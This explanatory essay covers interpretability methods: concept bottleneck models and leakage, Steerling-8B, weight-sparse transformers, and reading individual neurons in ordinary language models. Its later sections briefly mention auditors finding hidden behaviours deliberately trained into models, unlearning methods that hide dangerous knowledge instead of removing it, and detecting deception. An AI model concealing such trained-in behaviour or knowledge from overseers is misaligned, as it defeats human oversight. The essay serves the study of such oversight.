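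*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. Such leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so developers can easily miss it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. So a model could get the wing colour right without using the part of the photograph that shows the wing.

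*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, as follows:

$$I(\hat C_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

*I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value, *Ĉ*, gives more information about the answer, *Y*, than its true value, *C*, does. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a measure of this kind on artificial data in which they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends.

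A low leakage score isn't always good, because a model can get one by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version that represents each concept with a list of numbers scored 0.098. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so information didn't have to leak through them.

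*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce leakage by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the network can't use what the list omits, and its accuracy can fall. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some designs therefore add a bypass for unnamed information, and that removing it can make performance much worse. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a bypass may carry the same concept a person is trying to correct. Designers with an incomplete list therefore have to accept some loss of accuracy or control.

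A longer list of concepts would help, but people have to label the training data for each one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method that takes less human work. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image, supplies the labels. The concepts are then only as reliable as CLIP, which may fail to detect what is in a particular image.

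### Bottlenecks in language models

Researchers were late to use bottlenecks in language models. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites work from 2025 as an early attempt to build concepts into a model's core structure. This is difficult because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common compromise, which adds an unnamed channel alongside the concepts and trains the model to keep concept information out of that channel.

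The largest test of this approach is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they used AI to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module rebuilds its hidden vector as a sum:

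$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here *k̂* comes from the named concepts, *û* from about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model learns for itself, and *ε* is whatever remains. The last step of the calculation is linear, so a user can split each token's score exactly into contributions from individual concepts. But the user can't see why a concept became active, because an ordinary transformer computes the concept activations.

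About 88% of the score comes from the concept module, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. In smaller experiments, the researchers removed *ε* so that everything had to pass through the module, but the model lost so much capability that they kept *ε*. To limit leakage, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and about half the time later. Even so, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information late in training.

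To measure the penalty, they trained small models with and without the module, on the same data and training schedule, over a thousandfold range of compute. They describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset, but their exponents suggest that it shrinks as compute grows. For models that generate text from left to right, *b* was 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. By the formula for *m*, this would reduce the compute multiplier by nearly two-thirds over that range.

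Most of this improvement may not continue. The concept library was the same size in every model, so it made up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest scale and only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its large share of the smallest readable models made their loss unusually high and the later improvement unusually steep. The simple power law, extended to Steerling-8B, predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A formula that includes a minimum possible loss came closer, predicting 2.61.

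The full-size model, Steerling-8B, was compared with other developers' models rather than with a matching model that lacked the concept module. It came within about 10% of their average benchmark score, although they had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but differences in data and training could have made the gap much larger or smaller.

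At first, the module was disappointing as a way to control the model. The researchers steered the pretrained model towards 72 random concepts and had an AI judge rate the text from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a problem they associate with rarer concepts. Pretraining had not included steering, so they added it to a later training phase.

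### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another way to make a network readable is to remove most of its connections and leave the concepts unnamed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first and gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to follow.

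The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit ruined performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not do the task without it.

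The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An *attention head*, a component that fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then writes the matching mark.

Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model determined how to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned, correctly, that a very long list would dilute the average and stop the model from detecting that it was inside a nested list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The mechanism was enough to work out this attack, whereas researchers found KataGo's blind spot only by attacking it.

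However, the researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same capability, both to train and to run. If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, a sparse model would have a loss 26% to 41% higher than an ordinary one trained with the same compute. Better software could reduce the extra compute needed, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

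At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest language models have many thousands of times more.

They also tried to interpret an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with *bridges* that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. If this works for larger models, developers could keep the efficient network and train a readable copy of only the behaviour they care about, such as deception.

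### Reading an ordinary network afterwards

The alternative is to train the most capable network possible and interpret it later. This sacrifices no capability, but it works only if the trained network is readable enough. Koh and colleagues found reason to doubt that in 2020, when they tried to recover the bird attributes from inside the standard network and got about 9% wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. Many researchers also believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so they trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

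In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

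Two other papers support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as circuits made of features from an additional network, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control one grammatical behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but its effect in both cases is to add "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

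This gives an overseer many new places to inspect. Unlike MuZero's decoder, neurons are part of the calculation, so changing them can change the result. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into models. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

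A readable neuron is a weak constraint point. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so switching off the one with the most relevant label may have little effect. A dictionary of neurons doesn't provide a verification point either, because nobody knows how to write "never deceive the user" as a condition on the neurons' activity.

There are also many neurons to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied in another Qwen model. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. But if *b* is 0.05, 2.9% corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute, so the weak activity is useful. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the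 share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may have a clear function, but an overseer who wants to know why the model wrote a word still has to work out how they combine.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short written descriptions could predict when a neuron would activate. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, an easier test than choosing between two similar passages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main reason for interpreting models is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so it matters which prompts researchers use. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the rare prompt that leads to harm.
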